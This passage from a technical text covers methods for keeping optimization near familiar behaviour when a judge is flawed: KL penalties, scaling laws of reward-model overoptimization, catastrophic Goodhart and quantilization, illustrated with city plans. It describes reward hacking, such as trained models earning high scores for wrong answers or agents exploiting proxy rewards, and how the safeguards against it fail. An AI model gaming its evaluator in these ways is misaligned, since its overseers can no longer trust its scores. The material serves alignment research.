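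This protects against a minority of bad models, but not against an error that all the models share. Imitators trained on similar text may well all allow the same simple, inhuman behavior. The method also needs the models to give similar probabilities to the same answers, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. For texts as long as a city plan, the method could return nothing most of the time.

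## Limiting departure with a KL penalty

The most common way to keep a search near its reference distribution is to penalize KL divergence from it. The search maximizes the judge's score minus a penalty for each nat of divergence, so it leaves familiar plans only where the score rises enough to outweigh the penalty. Developers can add this penalty to most training methods, and the optimal solution has a simple formula. The main weakness is that a search can make a very rare plan common while incurring only a small penalty.

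### The objective and its solution

The search chooses the optimized distribution p₁ to maximize

E₁[J(y)] − β × KL,

where J(y) is the judge's score for plan y, and β is the price of one nat in units of score. A large β keeps the search close to the reference, and a small β lets it go further. The best choice is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(J(y)/β) / Z.

Each plan's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(J(y)/β) over all plans, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation has four steps:

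1. Since KL = E₁[log(p₁(y)/p₀(y))], the objective is a single average, E₁[J(y) − β log(p₁(y)/p₀(y))].
2. Write J(y) as β log exp(J(y)/β) and combine the logarithms. The objective becomes −β E₁[log(p₁(y) / (p₀(y) exp(J(y)/β)))].
3. By the definition of p*, p₀(y) exp(J(y)/β) equals Z × p*(y). The objective is therefore β log Z − β E₁[log(p₁(y)/p*(y))].
4. The remaining average is the KL divergence from p₁ to p*, which is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because Z does not depend on p₁, the objective is highest when p₁ = p*.

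If developers cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it, the solution has the same form, with β chosen so that the divergence reaches the cap.

Suppose 80 percent of reference plans repave roads, 19.9 percent build a tram line, and 0.1 percent are polished proposals that hide a ruinous cost. The judge correctly scores repaving at 0.5 and trams at 0.7, but it scores the polished proposals at 1.0 when their true value is 0.

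| β | Repaving | Tram line | Polished proposal | KL (nats) | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 40% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 61% | 6% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 32% | 65% | 4.31 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

As β falls, the search shifts from repaving to trams, and true value rises a little. It then shifts to the overrated proposals, and true value collapses while the average score keeps rising. The best result would be a tram line every time, but no β produces it, because the formula depends only on a plan's reference probability and its score.

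### The reference as a prior

The formula for p* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference distribution as the prior, exp(J(y)/β) as the evidence from the judge, and p* as the updated belief about which plans to propose. Maximizing the penalized objective is then the same as bringing p₁ as close as possible to p* in KL divergence.

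Interpreting KL-penalized optimization as a Bayesian update explains some features of the penalty. A plan with zero prior probability stays at zero whatever its score. A smaller β gives the judge's evidence more weight. A correct update on bad evidence still leads to a bad conclusion, so the penalty can't repair a wrong score.

Korbak and colleagues also show that, without a penalty, the best policy always returns the highest-scoring output, or chooses among several that tie for first place. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable in a language model even if the reward were perfect, because a useful model produces varied text. They concede that people sometimes want only the best output, as in translation. A city may also want only one plan, but varied output would still let its evaluators compare several proposals before choosing.

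The Bayesian reading separates two ways to fail. Developers can define the wrong target p*, or their training can miss the target they defined. However, Korbak and colleagues note that this reading gives little guidance on choosing β.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats KL control as matching a target distribution. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that is always correct gets the maximum reward, and the KL penalty determines which of them training should produce. As β approaches zero, p* approaches the reference distribution restricted to correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged.

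### What a KL budget permits

As an earlier example showed, a search can return a one-in-a-million plan 1 percent of the time for only about 0.08 nats. Suppose it instead raises the plan to 10 percent and scales down all other plans in proportion. The density ratio of the rare plan is 0.1/0.000001 = 100,000, and for every other plan it is 0.9/0.999999, or about 0.9. The divergence is

KL = 0.1 × log(100,000) + 0.9 × log(0.9) ≈ 1.151 − 0.095 ≈ 1.06 nats.

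The coverage coefficient C is about 10,000. If the rare plan had started with a probability of one in a billion, the KL divergence would rise by only 0.69 nats, to 1.75. A KL limit that sounds modest may therefore let a search propose a disastrous plan one time in ten, even though ordinary planners would almost never propose it.

A fixed penalty per nat gives more protection here than a cap on total KL divergence if the judge's scores have a fixed range. When scores run from 0 to 1, the normalizing constant Z is at least 1, so no plan can be more than exp(1/β) times as likely under the optimized distribution p* as under the reference distribution. At β = 0.2 this limit is about 148, which keeps a plan with a reference probability of one in a million below 0.015 percent. At β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, and the same plan could reach 2.2 percent. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, too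 large to restrict that plan's probability.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish good departures from bad ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training with imperfect automatic checks, argues formally that a KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference but not on which answers are correct. It therefore limits how much the policy changes, while the reward determines the direction. For example, a plan for a tram line and a plan with a concealed disaster receive the same penalty if they have the same probability under the reference.

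### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first detailed measurements of how true value changes with KL. Having people rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

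They used two kinds of search. In best-of-n, the system draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The other was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. With d = √KL, and the gold score R measured from the starting model's average, the fitted curves were

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

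The coefficients a and b depend on the search method and the proxy. In both curves, a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and return to its starting level at d = 5, or 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

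Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and so gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients mostly to different kinds of error. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would pick up some noise along with real quality, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but never fall. They think the fall comes mainly from distribution shift. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this is true of ordinary answers, and it may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

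They also varied the strength of an explicit KL penalty. In their setup, a stronger penalty acted like early stopping, because the policy settled sooner, at a gold score that an unpenalized run would have passed through anyway. At any given KL, runs with a penalty reached higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. This fits the derivation above, since p* has the highest judge score attainable at its KL and the objective does not include true value.

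Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm also limited how far each update could move from a recent version of the policy, which slowed the growth of KL even without an explicit penalty. And stopping early helps only if developers know when to stop. The experimenters could use the gold model to find the peak, but a developer with only the proxy sees a score that keeps rising.

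A KL limit that is safe for one search method may be wrong for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal.

### Training without a separate reward model

Newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on people's comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the formula for p* to give the score, J(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant. The policy's density ratios can therefore serve as scores, and training adjusts the policy until those scores agree with the comparisons.

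Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones. As KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With looser KL limits, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. The smallest model did worst, and IPO was the least prone to overoptimization.

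The cause is partly a lack of data about most possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three answers, where A is preferred to B in one comparison and B to A in the other. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B fits these data as well as possible. So does a policy that always gives answer C, which was in neither comparison. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved probability to sequences absent from the data. A system that learned from residents' comparisons of city plans could likewise end up proposing a plan no resident had seen.

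### Measurements from 2026

Two recent studies repeat these measurements with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget a given amount of comparison data can support. In their model, true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the search learns about them only from M pairwise comparisons. With a budget of K nats, the expected gain in true value is at most

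σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2πM)}),

where π is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The limit from K follows from a standard inequality, by which the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes this σ√(2K). An 8-nat budget can therefore gain at most 4 standard deviations, even with a perfect judge. The limit from M arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest.

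The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 more nats. The search misses available gains if the budget is smaller than this and risks overoptimization if it is larger.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used best-of-n with n up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. A fit to the square root of log M explained 99 percent of the variation in the highest gold score for the smallest proxy and 97 percent for the largest. Sampling from an approximation of p* instead of using best-of-n gave nearly the same fit. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The study also used a gold model instead of people and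 did not train any policies against the proxies.

In the other study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models to judge creative writing. This is closer to the case of a value judge, because no rule can decide which story is better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges on its labels and used them to train story-writing models with a form of DPO that compares new stories throughout training.

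A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicted its usefulness in training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, writers trained by the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. In another test, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge did with 82.3 percent accuracy.

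The weakest penalty gave the best results. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. This doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe in general. Raychev and colleagues had only smoothed records of KL, and they say the data do not identify a safe limit. The gold judge also came from the same model family as the smaller judges and had trained them, so they may share errors that don't show up in its ratings. In one setting, 94 percent of stories from the highest-rated version of a writer had the same opening line. A different language model compared the best writers from the two kinds of judge and chose those from the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive.

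### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a KL penalty can work depends partly on how extreme the judge's errors get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as true value plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that X exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so that exp(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. If the error is light-tailed, as when it follows a bell curve, that chance shrinks at least exponentially fast.

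With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues construct one as follows:

1. Choose a large threshold t and a target c for the increase in the average score.
2. Raise the probability of plans scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative odds, and scale down the rest.
3. These plans score at least t, so they add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average.
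4. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) × log(1/P), where P is the original chance of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls toward zero as t rises.

The table shows how much KL divergence it takes to raise the average score by at least about 10. The chance of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
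|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The top row of the heavy-tailed column is the one-in-a-million example from earlier. In the rows below it, the policy behaves like the reference almost all the time and very occasionally returns a plan with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence must have nearly the same average true value as the reference. The score can therefore go to infinity with no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

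The opposite result holds under stronger assumptions. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of p* grows without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero.

These results describe extremes, and Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would necessarily find the bad policies. They consider failure more likely when developers cap KL or adjust β to hold it near a target. Under a cap, a policy can raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme, and stay under the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back toward the reference. A judge that scores plans from 0 to 1 can't make an error larger than 1, so its average score can't go to infinity. Limiting the range is a drawback if true value is heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading program, because the program would then ignore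 the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token strings and, with Starling, 16,000 chatbot-written texts. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, although Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found only small rewards on text that the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

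Independence is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice, and show that a weaker condition is not enough. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge is exactly right about plans with true values above 1 or below −1, while its errors on the plans in between average zero but vary widely. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from these middle plans, so stricter selection eventually favors plans with true values of at most 1 over better ones.

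Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall even though reward models appear light-tailed. City plans could realistically have the same problem, since whatever makes a plan easy to overrate, such as a hidden cost, may also make it bad. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of current training methods.

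### Where developers still use the penalty

Many developers now drop the penalty when a program can check the answer. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a model to solve mathematics problems through long chains of reasoning. They started from GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and normally includes a KL penalty. They considered the penalty unnecessary because a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point, so they removed it. Their reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known solution and −1 otherwise. They chose this rule over a reward model because policies often hack reward models.

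The trained model scored 50 on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 for a basic version of GRPO. It is unclear how much removing the penalty contributed, because the reported results cover only the effects of other changes. The system still limited how far each update could change a token's probability, but the total departure can still become large over many updates.

*UloRL* (2025) also drops the KL penalty when training on very long outputs. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out for rewards based on fixed rules. The reason can be practical, as in *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics questions, where the policy and the reference model together did not fit in the memory of the two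 available processors.

The penalty can still help when answers can be checked directly, for reasons unrelated to a judge's errors. In the controlled experiments of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were rare, and its error rate rose during training. The KL term measured divergence from a recent version of the policy instead of a fixed reference, so it stabilized learning but did not keep the model near familiar outputs.

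Dropping the penalty is easier to defend with a reliable check because the check stays accurate on unfamiliar outputs. If the correct answer is 42, a program can recognize it after a strange argument as easily as after a textbook one. In the earlier error bound, √(C × ε²), ε therefore stays close to zero however large C becomes. For a learned judge, ε is measured only on the reference distribution, and without a penalty nothing in the objective limits C.

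Automatic checks can also be wrong, and the penalty matters more when they are. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an error-prone check. Without a penalty, the share of bad answers ends at either zero or 100 percent, depending on the check's errors. With a penalty of any strength, the share settles in between, where the push from the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the reference. The penalty prevents total collapse but also prevents complete success when the check is mostly right.

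Removing the penalty is riskier with learned judges. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics problems with a language model as the judge. Even though the judge had the correct answers, the trained model learned to get high scores for wrong ones, and its true accuracy collapsed. Their alternative to the KL penalty favors policies whose average score changes little when the model's parameters change slightly. They argue that hacks often depend on narrow peaks in the judge's score, such as those caused by a particular format that the judge misgrades. This method prevented the collapse and did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, but their theory does not cover a judge that is wrong over a broad region.

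Some developers keep the penalty for this reason. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, uses a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent overoptimization. A judge of city plans is more like a judge of papers than a check on a mathematics answer, because neither plans nor papers have an answer key.

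## Quantilization, or choosing at random among the best familiar plans

A KL penalty limits the average departure from the reference distribution, so a search can still make one very rare plan common. Quantilization limits the departure for each plan separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in 2015. A quantilizer draws a plan at random from, say, the top 10 percent of familiar plans instead of taking the best one. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score.

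### The procedure

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. Rank all plans by the judge's score.
2. Starting from the top, keep plans until their reference probabilities add up to q. If the last plan would take the total past q, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Divide the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw one plan at random from the result.

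For example, with q = 0.25:

| Plan | Judge's score | Reference probability | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the riverside road to cars | 0.9 | 5% | 20% |
| Build a tram line | 0.7 | 15% | 60% |
| Add bus lanes | 0.6 | 30% | 20% |
| Repave roads | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The first two plans become four times as likely. Bus lanes fall across the cutoff, so only 5 of their 30 percentage points are kept. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the reference. As q approaches zero, it always returns the highest-scoring plan that the reference can produce. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that exaggerates every difference but ranks plans correctly does no harm.

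Nobody can list every plan for a real city, but sampling gives a good approximation. For q = 0.01, a system can draw 10,000 plans from the reference, score them all, and pick one at random from the top 100. Best-of-n is a similar method that picks the highest-scoring plan in the sample instead.

### A limit on every plan

Under a quantilizer, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. The density ratio is exactly 1/q for plans above the cutoff, lower for a plan at the cutoff, and zero for plans below it.

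Taylor's main guarantee follows in one line. Let c(y) be any hidden cost of plan y that the judge's score leaves out, with c(y) never negative. If p₁ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

E₁[c] = Σ p₁(y)c(y) ≤ Σ (p₀(y)/q) × c(y) = E₀[c]/q.

Drawing from the top 10 percent therefore causes at most 10 times the expected hidden harm of ordinary plans, and drawing from the top 1 percent causes at most 100 times as much. The evaluators only need reason to believe that ordinary plans cause little hidden harm on average, and don't have to know what the harm is or which plans cause it.

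If the cutoff falls between two plans, every plan the quantilizer can return has a density ratio of 1/q. The distance measures are then C = 1/q, the average ratio, and KL = log(1/q), the average logarithm of the ratio. If the cutoff splits a plan, both measures are lower.

Limiting the largest probability ratio protects much better against rare disasters than limiting the ratio's average logarithm, the KL divergence. In an earlier example, a search with a KL divergence of 1.06 nats raised the probability of a one-in-a-million plan to 10 percent. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence has q ≈ 0.35 and can raise that plan's probability to at most 2.9 in a million.

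For a value judge, the relevant hidden cost is the amount by which the judge overrates a plan, max(J(y) − V(y), 0). Evaluators can estimate its average on reference plans, m, by comparing scores with the verdicts of informed panels. Since true value is never lower than the score minus the overrating,

E₁[V] ≥ E₁[J] − m/q.

If m = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's plans are worth, on average, at most 0.1 less than their scores. The earlier bound, √(C × ε²), becomes ε/√q and is sometimes lower. A judge that is perfect on 99 percent of reference plans and overrates the rest by one point has m = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, so at q = 0.1 the new bound is 0.1 and the old one is 0.32. If a judge overrates every plan by 0.1, the new bound is 1.0 and the old one is still 0.32. Both bounds hold, so evaluators can use the lower one.

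### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal in a specific sense. Among all ways of choosing a plan that keep the expected hidden cost within 1/q times that of the reference, whatever the hidden cost may be, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose some rule makes a plan y* more than 1/q times as likely as the reference does. Imagine a hidden cost of 1/p₀(y*) on that plan and zero on all others. Its expected value is exactly 1 under the reference but more than 1/q under the rule, which breaks the condition. So every acceptable rule must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.
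2. Under that cap, the way to get the highest expected score is to raise the best-scoring plans to the cap, one after another, until the probability runs out. This is the quantilizer.

The first step assumes a worst-case cost. Someone who knew more about which plans the judge gets wrong could do better by avoiding them. Quantilization is the best response when all you know is that ordinary plans have a low hidden cost on average.

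Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that the quantilizer's bound on hidden cost doesn't hold for a rule that always returns the one plan with the best mix of score and familiarity. As with the land-use maps earlier, always returning one plan from a large space gives that plan an enormous density ratio, and all the hidden cost could lie in it. The KL-penalized objective avoids this problem only because its solution is a probability distribution, so a system that follows it has to keep drawing at random.

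### What the guarantee assumes

Carey set out the assumptions in a framework called the robust reward problem. It consists of a set of possible actions, an explicit reward that the designer wrote down, a set of possible implicit rewards that the designer left out, and a distribution of human demonstrations. True performance is the sum of explicit and implicit reward. For a value judge, the explicit reward is the score J(y), the demonstrations are the reference plans, and the implicit reward is the hidden value H(y) = V(y) − J(y).

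Without any restriction on hidden value, no rule could guarantee anything, so the framework requires that E₀[H] be at least −k for some known k. The reasoning is that good teachers will show in their behavior anything they leave out of their instructions. For example, planners may forget to tell the judge that streets need drains, but their own plans will include them.

Which rule has the best guarantee then depends on how extreme hidden value can be:

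| Limits on hidden value | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c, but losses can be unlimited | Quantilizer | E₁[J] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −c, but gains can be unlimited | Optimizing or imitating, depending on the numbers | The larger of (highest score − c) and (E₀[J] − k) |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating | E₀[J] − k |

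The first row includes a term with c because hidden benefits in some reference plans can mask hidden losses in others. If k = 0.01, q = 0.1 and c = 0, the quantilizer can lose at most 0.1. If c is 0.1 instead, it can lose up to 1.0, because the 90 percent of plans it discards may each have had a hidden benefit of 0.1, offsetting a large loss among the plans it keeps.

When gains have no limit, one unremarkable plan might have a hidden benefit so large that it could keep the reference average above −k even if every other plan fell short by the full c. A quantilizer might discard that plan and keep the others, so it can't guarantee more than the better of the two simple rules does. An optimizer is guaranteed at least the highest score minus c.

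If hidden losses and gains are both unlimited, any departure from the reference can be disastrous. Suppose plan A has a hidden loss of 1,000 and plan B has a hidden gain of 500. The reference picks A 10 percent of the time and B 20 percent, so it breaks even on average. A rule that doubles A's probability to 20 percent and halves B's to 10 percent loses 150 on average, and multiplying the hidden loss and gain by a million would multiply that average loss by a million.

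Evaluators of a value judge can avoid part of this difficulty. The bound E₁[V] ≥ E₁[J] − m/q needs no upper limit on hidden value, because m counts only overrated plans. The three cases matter when evaluators know only the net result, for instance that a country's past plans turned out acceptably on the whole.

Measuring m doesn't help if ordinary plans have extreme effects. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor identified. A rezoning might determine, through a long chain of accidents, which companies and people settle in a city. If half of all ordinary plans eventually did 1,000 points of unforeseen good and the other half 1,000 points of harm, the net effect would be zero, but m would be about 500. With q = 0.1, the guarantee would then be worthless because it would allow a loss of about 5,000.

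### Three experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that an optimizer could exploit:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True performance | What the optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | About 3,800 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
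| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, where q was 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy.

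The quantilizers achieved better true performance than the optimizer in all three tasks, but they outperformed plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 performed substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

This pattern doesn't match the theory, because Hopper gave the best result but only Video Pinball satisfied the assumptions. In Video Pinball, trapping the ball can only lower true performance, so hidden value never rises above zero. Hidden value had no such limit in the other two tasks.

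The trained networks only approximated quantilizers, which may explain the mismatch. The top 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games, too few to teach a network to play. A true quantilizer's game score can only rise as q falls, but the networks' scores showed no clear trend, so the pinball experiment hardly tested the guarantee. In Hopper, the top 1 percent still contained about 38 demonstrations, and these also had better true performance than the average demonstration.

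Filtered behavior cloning is the same training step under another name. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses it, in one setting keeping the 10 percent of recorded runs with the highest returns and imitating those. The aim there is to improve performance on a trusted reward, but the procedure would also limit the damage from a flawed one.

### Ten small choices

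The guarantee applies to a single draw. If a system quantilizes each of T separate decisions, a particular sequence of choices can become (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. At q = 0.5, each decision looks mild, but ten of them can make a sequence 1,024 times as likely.

Suppose a city grants ten building permits one at a time. Half of all ordinary permits are for sites on the flood plain, and the judge scores those sites higher because the land is cheap. Ordinary planners would put all ten buildings there about once in 1,024 times. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring half for each permit puts all ten there every time.

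The remedy is to quantilize once over whole packages of ten permits. With q = 0.5, the all-flood-plain package then becomes at most twice as likely, or about one in 512. This costs some of the score. Imagine two decisions, each with options whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and set q = 1/8:

| Method | Average total score | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Draw both from the reference | 1.00 | 1 |
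| Quantilize the pair together | 1.67 | 8 |
| Quantilize each decision separately | 1.88 | 64 |

Quantilizing the pair keeps about three quarters of the gain at an eighth of the risk. But the restriction becomes severe over a long series of decisions. If a system makes ten decisions separately and must keep the overall ratio at 10, it can discard only the bottom 21 percent of options each time, since 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.1.

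Drawing each decision separately is safe if the hidden harms of the decisions add up, because the expected harm of each decision, and therefore the total, grows by at most a factor of 1/q. But harm often depends on the combination of decisions, as it does on the flood plain. In an extreme example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each choice as a 0 or a 1 and later runs the record as software. At q = 0.5, no single trade becomes more than twice as likely, but a million trades could encode any harmful program that fits in a million bits.

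### Penalties attached to states

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied quantilization to tasks with many steps, but the designer has to supply a threshold. The paper does not settle whether an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns. Vanessa Kosoy gave a more general treatment a year later. Her two pieces on the subject appear in *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index of writing on the method.

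Kosoy assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each state the world passes through. Let μ₀(s) and μ₁(s) be the shares of discounted time that the reference policy and the new policy spend in state s, and let η be the largest average penalty thought possible under the reference. The best policy maximizes

average reward − η × (the largest value of μ₁(s)/μ₀(s) over all states s).

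The second term is the worst case, in which the whole penalty falls on the state whose share has grown most. An earlier example compared two policies with monthly chances of 1 and 2 percent of sending a district into permanent decline. The district spent 50 percent of the time in decline under the first policy and 66 percent under the second. The largest ratio is therefore 1.32, and the expected penalty can rise by at most 32 percent. Multiplying the largest ratios of the separate decisions would have doubled this limit every month, soon making it too high to be useful.

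The resulting policy no longer draws from a top fraction, because how often it can visit a state depends on how often it visits the states that lead there. For example, a city has to dig a tunnel before it can run trains through it. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a fixed percentage, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may need to choose actions at random. An algorithm can compute such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

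These results require a finite list of states and a known chance of moving from each to the next. A state must also record everything that affects the hidden cost. In the permit example, it would have to include the number of buildings already on the flood plain. Otherwise, the penalty would depend on the city's history and the guarantee would fail.

### When the top fraction is mostly bad

Even for a single draw, a quantilizer can return bad plans if q is poorly chosen for the judge. Suppose 89 percent of reference plans are mediocre, with both a score and a true value of 0.5. Another 10 percent are good, with both a score and a true value of 0.8. The remaining 1 percent score 1.0 but have a true value of 0.

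| q | Share of overrated plans | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 0.11 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

If q is too large, mediocre plans crowd out the good ones, and if it is too small, only the overrated plans remain. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until a failure that may be sudden. *Embedded Agency* explains why the method works by comparing it to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, but someone who picks the apple that looks best by a faulty test may get the rotten one every time.

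The guarantee holds in every row of the table. Here m is 0.01, and the gap between score and true value is exactly m/q. An evaluator who knew m could subtract m/q from each average score and find that q = 0.11 gives the best result. If a different judge gave high scores only to bad plans, any selection by score would make matters worse, and only a better judge would help.

A variant draws from all plans that score within a fixed margin of the top score, rather than from a fixed share of the reference. It avoids mediocre plans more reliably, but it is more likely to keep only bad ones. In the example, a margin of 0.1 leaves only plans scoring at least 0.9, all of which are worthless.

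Another option is to set a modest goal that many ordinary plans can reach. If the evaluators cap all scores at 0.8, the good and the overrated plans tie for first place. A quantilizer that divides probability among tied plans in proportion to the reference then returns a good one 91 percent of the time, even at q = 0.01. This works only if people can tell in advance that safe plans reach the cap.

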